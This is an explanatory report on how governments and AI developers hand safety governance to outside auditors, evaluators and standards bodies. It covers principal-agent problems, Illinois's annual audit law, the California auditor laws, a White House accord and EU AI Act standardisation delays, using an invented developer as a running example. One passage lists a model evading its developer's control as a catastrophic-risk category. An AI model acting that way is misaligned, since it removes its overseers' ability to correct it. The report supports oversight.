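# Delegating AI governance tasks to third parties: auditors, standards bodies and evaluators, and how delegation can fail

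## What does it mean to delegate an AI governance task, and why do it?

AI governance is the work of deciding what AI developers must do to keep their systems safe and secure, and of checking whether they do it. Governments and developers do some of this work themselves and hand some of it to outside organisations, such as committees that write technical standards, laboratories that test models and firms that audit companies. Delegation means giving an outside body a governance task that the government or company would otherwise do itself, while remaining answerable for the result. For example, a minister who lets a private firm inspect AI developers still has to explain to parliament why an inspection missed something.

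Delegating such tasks to third parties is common outside AI. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), describes federal programmes in which private bodies assess imported food, children's products, medical devices and workplace electrical equipment. The practice is new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that rigorous auditing of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, did not yet exist in the form they envisioned. The first US state laws that call for outside checks are also recent.

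### Four tasks and one invented developer

Larkmoor, an invented company, sells online access to a general-purpose model it trained and is about to release a new version. A hospital group wants to buy access, an insurer is pricing a policy for the company, and a regulator worries that criminals could use the model to break into computer networks. Four outside bodies each do a different job.

| Task | Who does it | What comes out | Who relies on it |
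|---|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | A committee at a standards body | A document that requires, among other things, a test of hacking ability before each release | Larkmoor's engineers, the tester, the auditor, and the regulator that cites the document in its rules |
| Testing models | A specialist laboratory | A measurement: the model completed 30 of 200 practice break-ins | Larkmoor, which must decide on the release, and the auditor |
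| Auditing organisations | An audit firm | A reported conclusion on whether Larkmoor met the standard and followed its own safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold | The regulator, the hospital group and the insurer |
| Approving the auditors | An accreditation body | Formal recognition that the audit firm is competent and independent | The regulator, and any reader of the audit report who does not know the firm |

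The committee's choices constrain everyone below it in the table. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance standards from design standards. For a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge, so a perfectly good steel pipe would fail. For Larkmoor, the committee might require safeguards that stop a stated share of attempted break-ins, or one particular filter.

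A body that writes a standard does not have to check whether anyone follows it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for many industries, but a company that wants a certificate must go to a separate body (ISO, *Conformity assessment*). Someone must still keep the standard current. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a standard fit for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been useless by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added images. They want a standing board that owns the audit criteria and revises them.

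A test result needs interpretation. Thirty break-ins out of 200 may be alarming or harmless, depending on how hard the exercises were and where the standard sets the limit. The result also doesn't show whether the laboratory tested the version that customers will get, or whether Larkmoor's managers read the result before they approved the release. The auditor checks both, using records, logs and interviews. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company from one component in isolation. They point out that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it to customers.

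### Who is checking, and what the result is worth

The common vocabulary for such work comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), written by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for products, services and organisations of every kind. They sort checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself or its own product, as when Larkmoor's safety team tests Larkmoor's model. The check is still first-party if Larkmoor brings in a consultant it controls. A second-party check comes from somebody with a user's interest in what is being checked, such as the hospital group when it runs trials before signing a contract. A third-party check comes from a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in what is being checked.

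ISO/IEC class regulators as second parties because they act for consumers and the public, whereas *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts US Food and Drug Administration officials as third-party auditors when they examine a medical AI tool. The ISO/IEC usage is more helpful for discussing delegation, because a regulator that sends its own inspectors has not delegated the inspection. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. An audit firm can therefore take Larkmoor's fee and remain a third party, although a developer that chooses and pays its auditor has obvious ways to pressure it.

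An AI evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is a structured check against criteria fixed beforehand, and it may use evaluations as evidence. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product or organisation meets a standard; when a company makes that statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is a statement that an auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. In EU law, a "notified body" is a certifier that a member state has designated, and in recent US state laws, an "independent verification organisation" is a private body approved to verify AI systems or developers.

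A company gets a certificate only if it passes its audit, so a buyer who sees only certificates learns less than the auditors found and doesn't hear about the companies that failed. How far the buyer can rely on a certificate depends on the audit's assurance level, meaning what the auditor saw and what it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues think is beyond current techniques.

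The chain of approvals in a third-party system has to end somewhere, and it ends with a first-party statement. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, and that some also let staff from similar bodies assess them.

### Regulator, intermediary, target

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, put this kind of arrangement in general form. The usual picture of regulation has a regulator (R), which makes rules, and a target (T), whose behaviour the rules are meant to change. They place an intermediary (I) between them:

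R → I → T

For Larkmoor, the audit firm is the intermediary, and the accreditation body adds another link to the chain. A regulator uses an intermediary for capacities that it lacks or finds expensive. These may include staff in the field, access to the target, expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of the people affected. An auditor who has applied a rule at several companies can also tell the regulator where the wording is vague and where compliance is impractical.

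With three parties, there are more ways for one to dominate another, which Abbott and colleagues call capture. In the familiar version, a company dominates its regulator. Larkmoor might instead win over the audit firm, more easily if it can shop among rival firms. The audit firm might also steer a regulator whose staff know less than it does. Abbott and colleagues report that inspection firms prefer desk audits to field audits because they cost less, and so press for rules that an inspector can check on paper. A regulator can also dominate its auditor and use it to give an impression of activity. *Enriching the RIT Framework*, a companion article by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), stresses how intermediaries are selected and who selects them.

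Economists look more narrowly at the link between the one who delegates and the one who does the work. A principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives it some power to decide. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whose account *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises, divided the cost of such a relationship into three parts:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

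Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching the agent, and bonding is what the agent spends on giving assurances of its good conduct. Residual loss is the value lost because, despite both, the agent still decides differently from how the principal would have. The underlying problem, which Bengt Holmström analysed in 1979 and which is now called hidden action, is that the principal sees the outcome but not the work behind it.

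Hidden action is a serious problem in auditing, because the principal often sees only a report. Suppose a regulator asks a firm to audit twenty developers, one of which is in serious breach. A firm that passes all twenty without opening a file is right about nineteen of them, while a diligent firm would spend far more to be right about all twenty. Unless the breach causes visible harm, a regulator that does not already know about it cannot tell from the twenty passes that the firm did no work.

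The regulator can pay for a back-check, an independent repeat of part of the work. If it repeats two of the twenty audits, picked at random, and compares only the verdicts, it has a one in ten chance of picking the developer in breach. Repeating ten raises the chance to one in two, but the regulator is then doing half the work it meant to hand over. Comparing measurements and working papers would be more effective, because the lazy firm skipped the work at all twenty companies and any repeated audit could reveal that.

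Abbott and colleagues object that the principal–agent model assumes the agent has power over the target. The objection matters here because even a perfectly loyal auditor fails if Larkmoor withholds the logs.

### The case for delegating, and the case against

The main argument for delegating despite these drawbacks is that governments lack enough skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and to adapt as fast as developers change their models, while private auditors can pay more and grow faster. Raji and colleagues noted a similar shortage in 2022, when a bill before the US Congress sought 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to deal with algorithms. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) is more ambitious and proposes a market that would draw private investment into new regulatory technologies. It also argues that leaving matters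 to industry creates a "democratic deficit", and calls for a public framework around the market to correct it.

Delegation also saves money. A single audit that all of Larkmoor's customers trust is cheaper than separate examinations of its model by the hospital group, the insurer and a hundred others, and the smaller buyers could not examine the model themselves at all.

Larkmoor also has good reason to keep some information secret. A full description of its safeguards would help people defeat them, and competitors would like to know its training methods. An auditor can study such material in confidence and publish a conclusion. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an outside auditor can also compare several developers, whereas competition and antitrust concerns largely confine internal auditors to their own company's systems.

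Another reason to delegate is distrust of self-assessment. Larkmoor's safety team works for a company that wants to ship its product. Apollo Research suggest that even in a well-meaning company, internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid slowing them down. Raji and colleagues add that internal auditors attend to regulators and customers and can overlook everyone else, as when a company that sells software to the police listens to them before the people in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

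Some of the people who make this case have a stake in it. Apollo Research is an outside auditor, and staff of several evaluation organisations helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. As evidence, Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which outsiders found safety problems that developers then fixed. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran those tests, so the tests are good evidence for outside scrutiny but weaker evidence for private scrutiny.

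*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a study of nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, argues that governments should do more of the work themselves. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially white-box tests, in which the tester can inspect the model's internal workings, and grey-box tests, which allow a partial view. It recommends this because the risks are grave, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight would do most of the governance audits, security audits and black-box tests, in which the tester only queries the model and reads its answers.

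Brundage and colleagues reply that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution and makes politically motivated investigations less likely, but they accept that a purely private system would be inadequate. The remaining dispute is mostly about who should run the deepest tests, and the answer depends a good deal on whether a government can recruit people able to run them.

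Others would let the companies check their own models for now. Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's own declaration is generally adequate where the consequences of failure are low, suitable penalties exist, or a faulty product can be taken off the market. Larkmoor's staff know the model better than any visitor, have full access to it, and can switch off a hosted model quickly. Their declaration is probably enough for a model whose worst failure is an embarrassing answer. The argument is much weaker for a model that can break into networks, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and a penalty deters only a company that expects to be caught.

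A better argument for waiting is that a bad check can be worse than none. Manheim and colleagues think that a proliferation of fixed and inconsistent audit standards is actively harmful, though they propose a standards board, not self-assessment, as the remedy. Apollo Research lists false confidence among the risks of its own work, along with "safety washing", which means using audits to look responsible. If the hospital group trusts a certificate from a careless audit and skips its own trials, it loses a safeguard.

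An outside check can fail at any of six points. The criteria may be vague, out of date or too narrow. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot safety standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element. The developer may refuse the access that the auditor needs. The auditor may lack the competence to understand what it sees, or the independence to report it accurately. Reporting fails when the findings stay with the company or reach outsiders in a form that conceals how little the auditor examined. Enforcement fails when a developer can release a model despite a bad report.

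## Which AI governance tasks are now given to outside parties?

By December 2026, one US state had required outside audits of frontier developers, and six companies had promised the White House they would hire auditors. The European Union requires a notified body to assess some high-risk AI systems and lets providers assess most of the others themselves. Several developers also let government institutes and private laboratories test their models before release. Most of these rules are untried, and the first compulsory audits in the US, for example, start in 2028.

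| Arrangement | Who checks whom | Criteria | When | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor hired by each large frontier developer checks that developer | The law's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | Every year from 2028 | The developer; the state and the public see a redacted report | Possible fines, but no ban on release |
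| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state designates and registers auditors | Rules on auditors' competence and independence | Designation criteria by 2028, registry by 2029 | The audited company | An auditor can lose its designation or registration |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator checks each of six companies | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Hiring by 31 December 2026 | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
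| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A notified body, or the provider itself | The Act's requirements | Before sale and after substantial changes | The provider, and authorities on request | The provider may not sell the system |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators test the riskiest general-purpose models | The systemic risks that the code covers | For each new model, with exceptions | The developer and the EU's AI Office | The AI Office can demand changes or impose fines |
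| Testing by US and UK institutes | Government staff test a developer's model | The institutes' own tests | By agreement | The developer and the government | The developer decides |

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to require large AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and the first to also require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley describes this change as a move from transparency to verification in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

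The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting their affiliates. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer from the previous section, has a model of that size and its annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2028. It qualifies on 1 January 2029, and from 1 April, 90 days later, it must hire an auditor every year. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

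The auditor's main criterion is a document that Larkmoor writes itself. The Act requires a published safety framework for catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
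- a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe Larkmoor's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models that Larkmoor uses only internally. The auditor reports whether Larkmoor has "substantially complied" with these duties and whether it has followed its framework. The auditor must also assess Larkmoor's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority.

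Larkmoor chooses its own thresholds, however, because the Act sets none. If its framework permits the release of any model that completes fewer than 150 of 200 practice break-ins, Larkmoor can sell a model that completes 140, and an honest auditor will report that the company followed its framework. The Act does require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, so an auditor could ask why Larkmoor's limit is so much looser than everyone else's. Still, an Illinois audit will be better evidence that a company follows its own framework than that its model is safe.

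Larkmoor also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and Larkmoor may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. No state body approves auditors under the Act, and a developer can keep the same auditor indefinitely.

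The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything Larkmoor publishes under the Act. The Act leaves open whether "materials" include the model itself, which matters if the auditor wants to repeat a test. Larkmoor may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for files that a thief could use, but they make it harder for the auditor to document its conclusions and for anyone to check them later.

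The report must list the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the staff involved, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the Act's requirements. These details give readers some idea of the assurance level. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, Larkmoor must publish it with a summary and send copies to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Larkmoor may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

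State officials can request the auditor's report, but they also receive it with the developer's redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected that they might obtain one, but the Act gives them no clear right to demand it. This is a serious weakness, because the company under suspicion first decides what the state may read.

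A bad report does not stop a release. The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips its audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Publication may deter Larkmoor more than the fines do, because the hospital group and the insurer can read that it departed from its framework.

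A developer may instead comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency recognises as equivalent. One condition is that the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. Congress was still debating AI legislation in the autumn of 2026.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

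*SB 813* (2026), in the text published by GovBuddy, creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO) for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show their qualifications and name the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free from the control of the companies it would assess. IVOs may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result.

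Every year, each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. Legislators will learn from these reports how the IVOs work, but not necessarily what they found at any particular developer.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 included a dedicated commission that would have published two sets of standards for AI systems: minimum standards for compliance with state law, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two tiers. Instead, it requires the existing agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards.

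Developers might still hire an IVO voluntarily, partly because of possible lawsuits. Under SB 813, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

*AB 1405* (2026), in the text published by CalMatters, establishes the registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term includes audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It probably excludes a private review that the hospital group commissions for its own purposes.

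Registration mainly requires an auditor to tell the agency which laws it audits against, which certifications it holds, which standards it applies and why it considers its methods accurate. The state publishes this information beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 requires an auditor's team to have the necessary skills, but sets no examination to check them. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (Transparency Coalition, 2026), published by a campaign group, describes the two California laws as establishing a licensing process for IVOs. That description is generous, because registration requires much less than a licence or an accreditation normally would.

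The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not assess a system or process that it materially designed or operated. People may not audit a company if, as its employees, they had a material role in the relevant work during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted bill bans job-seeking only during the audit, so a member of the audit team could accept an offer from Larkmoor the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules.

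Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, and the law requires neither of them to publish it. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, which would be very useful to a customer who obtained a copy. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. Members of the public, including the auditor's employees, can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from its register and refer the case for enforcement.

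Virginia has so far commissioned only a study. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill to reach legislators in early 2027.

### Six companies made a promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check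 that this monitoring works, and the company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

The outside assessor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If Larkmoor had signed and had designed its filter to stop 60% of attempted break-ins, an assessor who found that it stopped 60% would have to report that it was working. The wording also lets a company choose between an auditor, which inspects records, and an evaluator, which tests the model, although the two produce very different evidence.

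The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then too, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

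The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the deadline for the standards they are to check. That could be useful if the companies ask for their advice, although an auditor who helps design a control should not assess it. Stan also points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

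Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms for Axios as "police yourselves". That fairly describes the enforcement, since the auditor reports to the company's own board and the signatories called the accord only "morally binding". The accord may still have some practical value, because Illinois will need experienced auditors in 2028 and it should give several firms a year of practice at the companies they are most likely to audit.

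### The EU reserves notified bodies for some systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Article 43 sets out how the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the procedure depends on the system's intended use.

Most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, do not require a check by an outside party. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, under a procedure called internal control (Annex VI). This is a first-party check, in the previous section's terms.

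Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd, are the exception within Annex III. Their provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards written to match the Act, or common specifications that the European Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise, including when neither exists yet, the provider must go to a notified body under Annex VII. When the police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

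AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act follows the assessment procedure for the product. If a manufacturer uses Larkmoor's model in a diagnostic device that needs a notified body under medical device law, that body also checks compliance with the AI Act. The same model would need no outside assessment in a tool for sorting job applications.

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and later audits the provider periodically. Its certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider may not put the system on the EU market. If the system later falls short, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless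 the provider corrects the fault in time. Neither the Illinois law nor the White House accord gives an outside assessor comparable power to block sales.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Under that timetable, no provider has to complete either route before 2 December 2027.

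General-purpose models such as Larkmoor's fall under separate rules, which have applied since August 2025 and do not involve notified bodies. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require outside evaluation.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of that gap. Independent experts drafted it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified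 evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The shortage exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it benefits developers that do not search hard for one. The report that signatories send on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, offers some protection because it must include any available reports from the outside evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. It can restrict or withdraw a model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate one on its behalf. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but developers that refuse must still show by other means that they meet the Act's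 requirements.

### Developers also submit to voluntary tests

Several developers let the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test models before release for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The governments use their own staff, so this is not delegation, but it is still an outside check on the developer.

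CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader voluntary review, in which companies can submit their most powerful models to the federal government up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

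Outsiders know little about how the federal review works. Tech Policy Press objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the most important judgments would be made in classified settings, whereas reviews of drugs and vehicles involve published criteria or records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. In September, a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Test details that would help an attacker should stay secret, but that does not justify withholding the criteria for choosing models or the steps that follow a bad result.

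Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models by arrangement with developers. They are third parties in the full sense, but they have no legal right to access a model. The developer decides which version they see and for how long, and usually sets the confidentiality terms. If an evaluator finds something alarming a week before launch, only the developer can postpone the release.

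The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the companies' position on third-party assessment in an August 2025 report. It regards outside assessment as a complement to a developer's internal work, not a replacement. The new rules are mostly consistent with that position. The Code of Practice asks for outside tests in addition to the developer's own, the White House accord pairs an internal team with an external assessor, and Illinois leaves the risk assessments to the developer and has an auditor review the developer's compliance.

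The Forum's members have an interest in keeping control of their own testing, but their position is reasonable because outsiders who visit for a few weeks cannot watch a model throughout its training. Still, their argument supports having both internal and outside checks, and doesn't justify leaving the outside ones optional. A developer in a hurry can skip a voluntary test but cannot legally skip the Illinois audit.

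## What do standards bodies decide, and what happens when they are late or unbalanced?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their providers to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figures for either. Legislators left such details to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of European countries. They are well behind schedule. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards the European Commission requested in May 2023, and the EU had postponed its high-risk rules, partly because of the delay.

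### How a legal duty becomes a technical requirement

Since 1985, much of the EU's product law has set broad "essential requirements" and left specialists to work out the details in harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support a law. The Commission described this procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

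Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system with written procedures for testing, data management, incident reporting and ten other matters. The standard EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft) describes how to meet that duty. The dates below come from Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the catalogue entry in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

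| Step | Who acts | Progress of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | May 2023, revised June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in the joint committee, JTC 21 | Draft ready in October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments and vote | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed in June 2026, standard adopted 12 July |
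| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | October 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Still to come when the standard appeared |

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who draft the standards in working groups. Seven Commission officials take part as observers. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they don't vote or draft standards.

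After the vote, the Commission checks whether the standard meets the law's requirements. Its checklist covers clear wording, reproducible tests and consistency with EU legislation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Providers may show compliance in another way, but they then have to persuade the authorities that their method is good enough. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so those who write it have considerable influence over what the law requires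 in practice.

The presumption can be narrow. According to a guide by the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025), EN 18286 should eventually cover the first paragraph of Article 17 and one sentence on technical documentation. When the vendor updated the guide after publication, the Commission had not yet cited the standard, so the standard gave no presumption. Even after citation, a provider that follows EN 18286 will have to show separately that its system is accurate enough.

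### What the delay has done

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission is partly to blame because it sent its first request before legislators had agreed on the Act's final text, and its revised request of June 2025 left only about two months before the August deadline. The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026.

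The EU responded by giving companies more time. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) enacted the postponement agreed in May, so the rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, now start in December 2027. The reasons given in the preamble are the late standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

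Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. That extra time may not be enough. EN 18286 took almost a year to get from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, the risk-management standard would appear in about May 2027, leaving the Commission roughly half a year to assess and cite it before the Annex III rules begin. A serious dispute over the draft could use up that half-year. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late, the rules will apply without them unless legislators postpone the rules again.

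Providers that prepare without standards must decide for themselves what the Act requires. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that their internal documents may become the working definition of compliance, because courts and regulators will have little else to consult. The article acknowledges that a court could still reject a provider's interpretation. But the court would start from that interpretation, and people harmed by the provider's system may never learn that the provider wrote the standard used to judge their case.

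The delay also affects who does the checking, since providers of biometric AI cannot avoid a notified body without harmonised standards or common specifications.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the one sold by the invented developer Larkmoor. It refers developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

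### A fallback that the Commission has not used

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", when CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce standards that neglect fundamental rights. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. The missed deadlines seem to be the situation Article 41 was written for.

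The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance is quicker to produce, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The Commission has good reasons for this reluctance. It values the industry knowledge and broad agreement that go into a standard, and its own staff would struggle to match them. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that the copyright questions are unresolved and that using more common specifications before a wider reform could fragment the system. Still, the fallback puts little pressure on CEN and CENELEC if they know the Commission would rather wait for them.

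The Commission proposed the wider reform in October 2026. The proposal would cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results to support claims of compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still a long time in AI, and at that pace the standards requested in May 2023 would be due in May 2027.

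### Who writes the standards, and who can afford to

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that big technology companies dominate JTC 21. The group also complained that the committee publishes neither its minutes nor the interests its members represent, according to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry.

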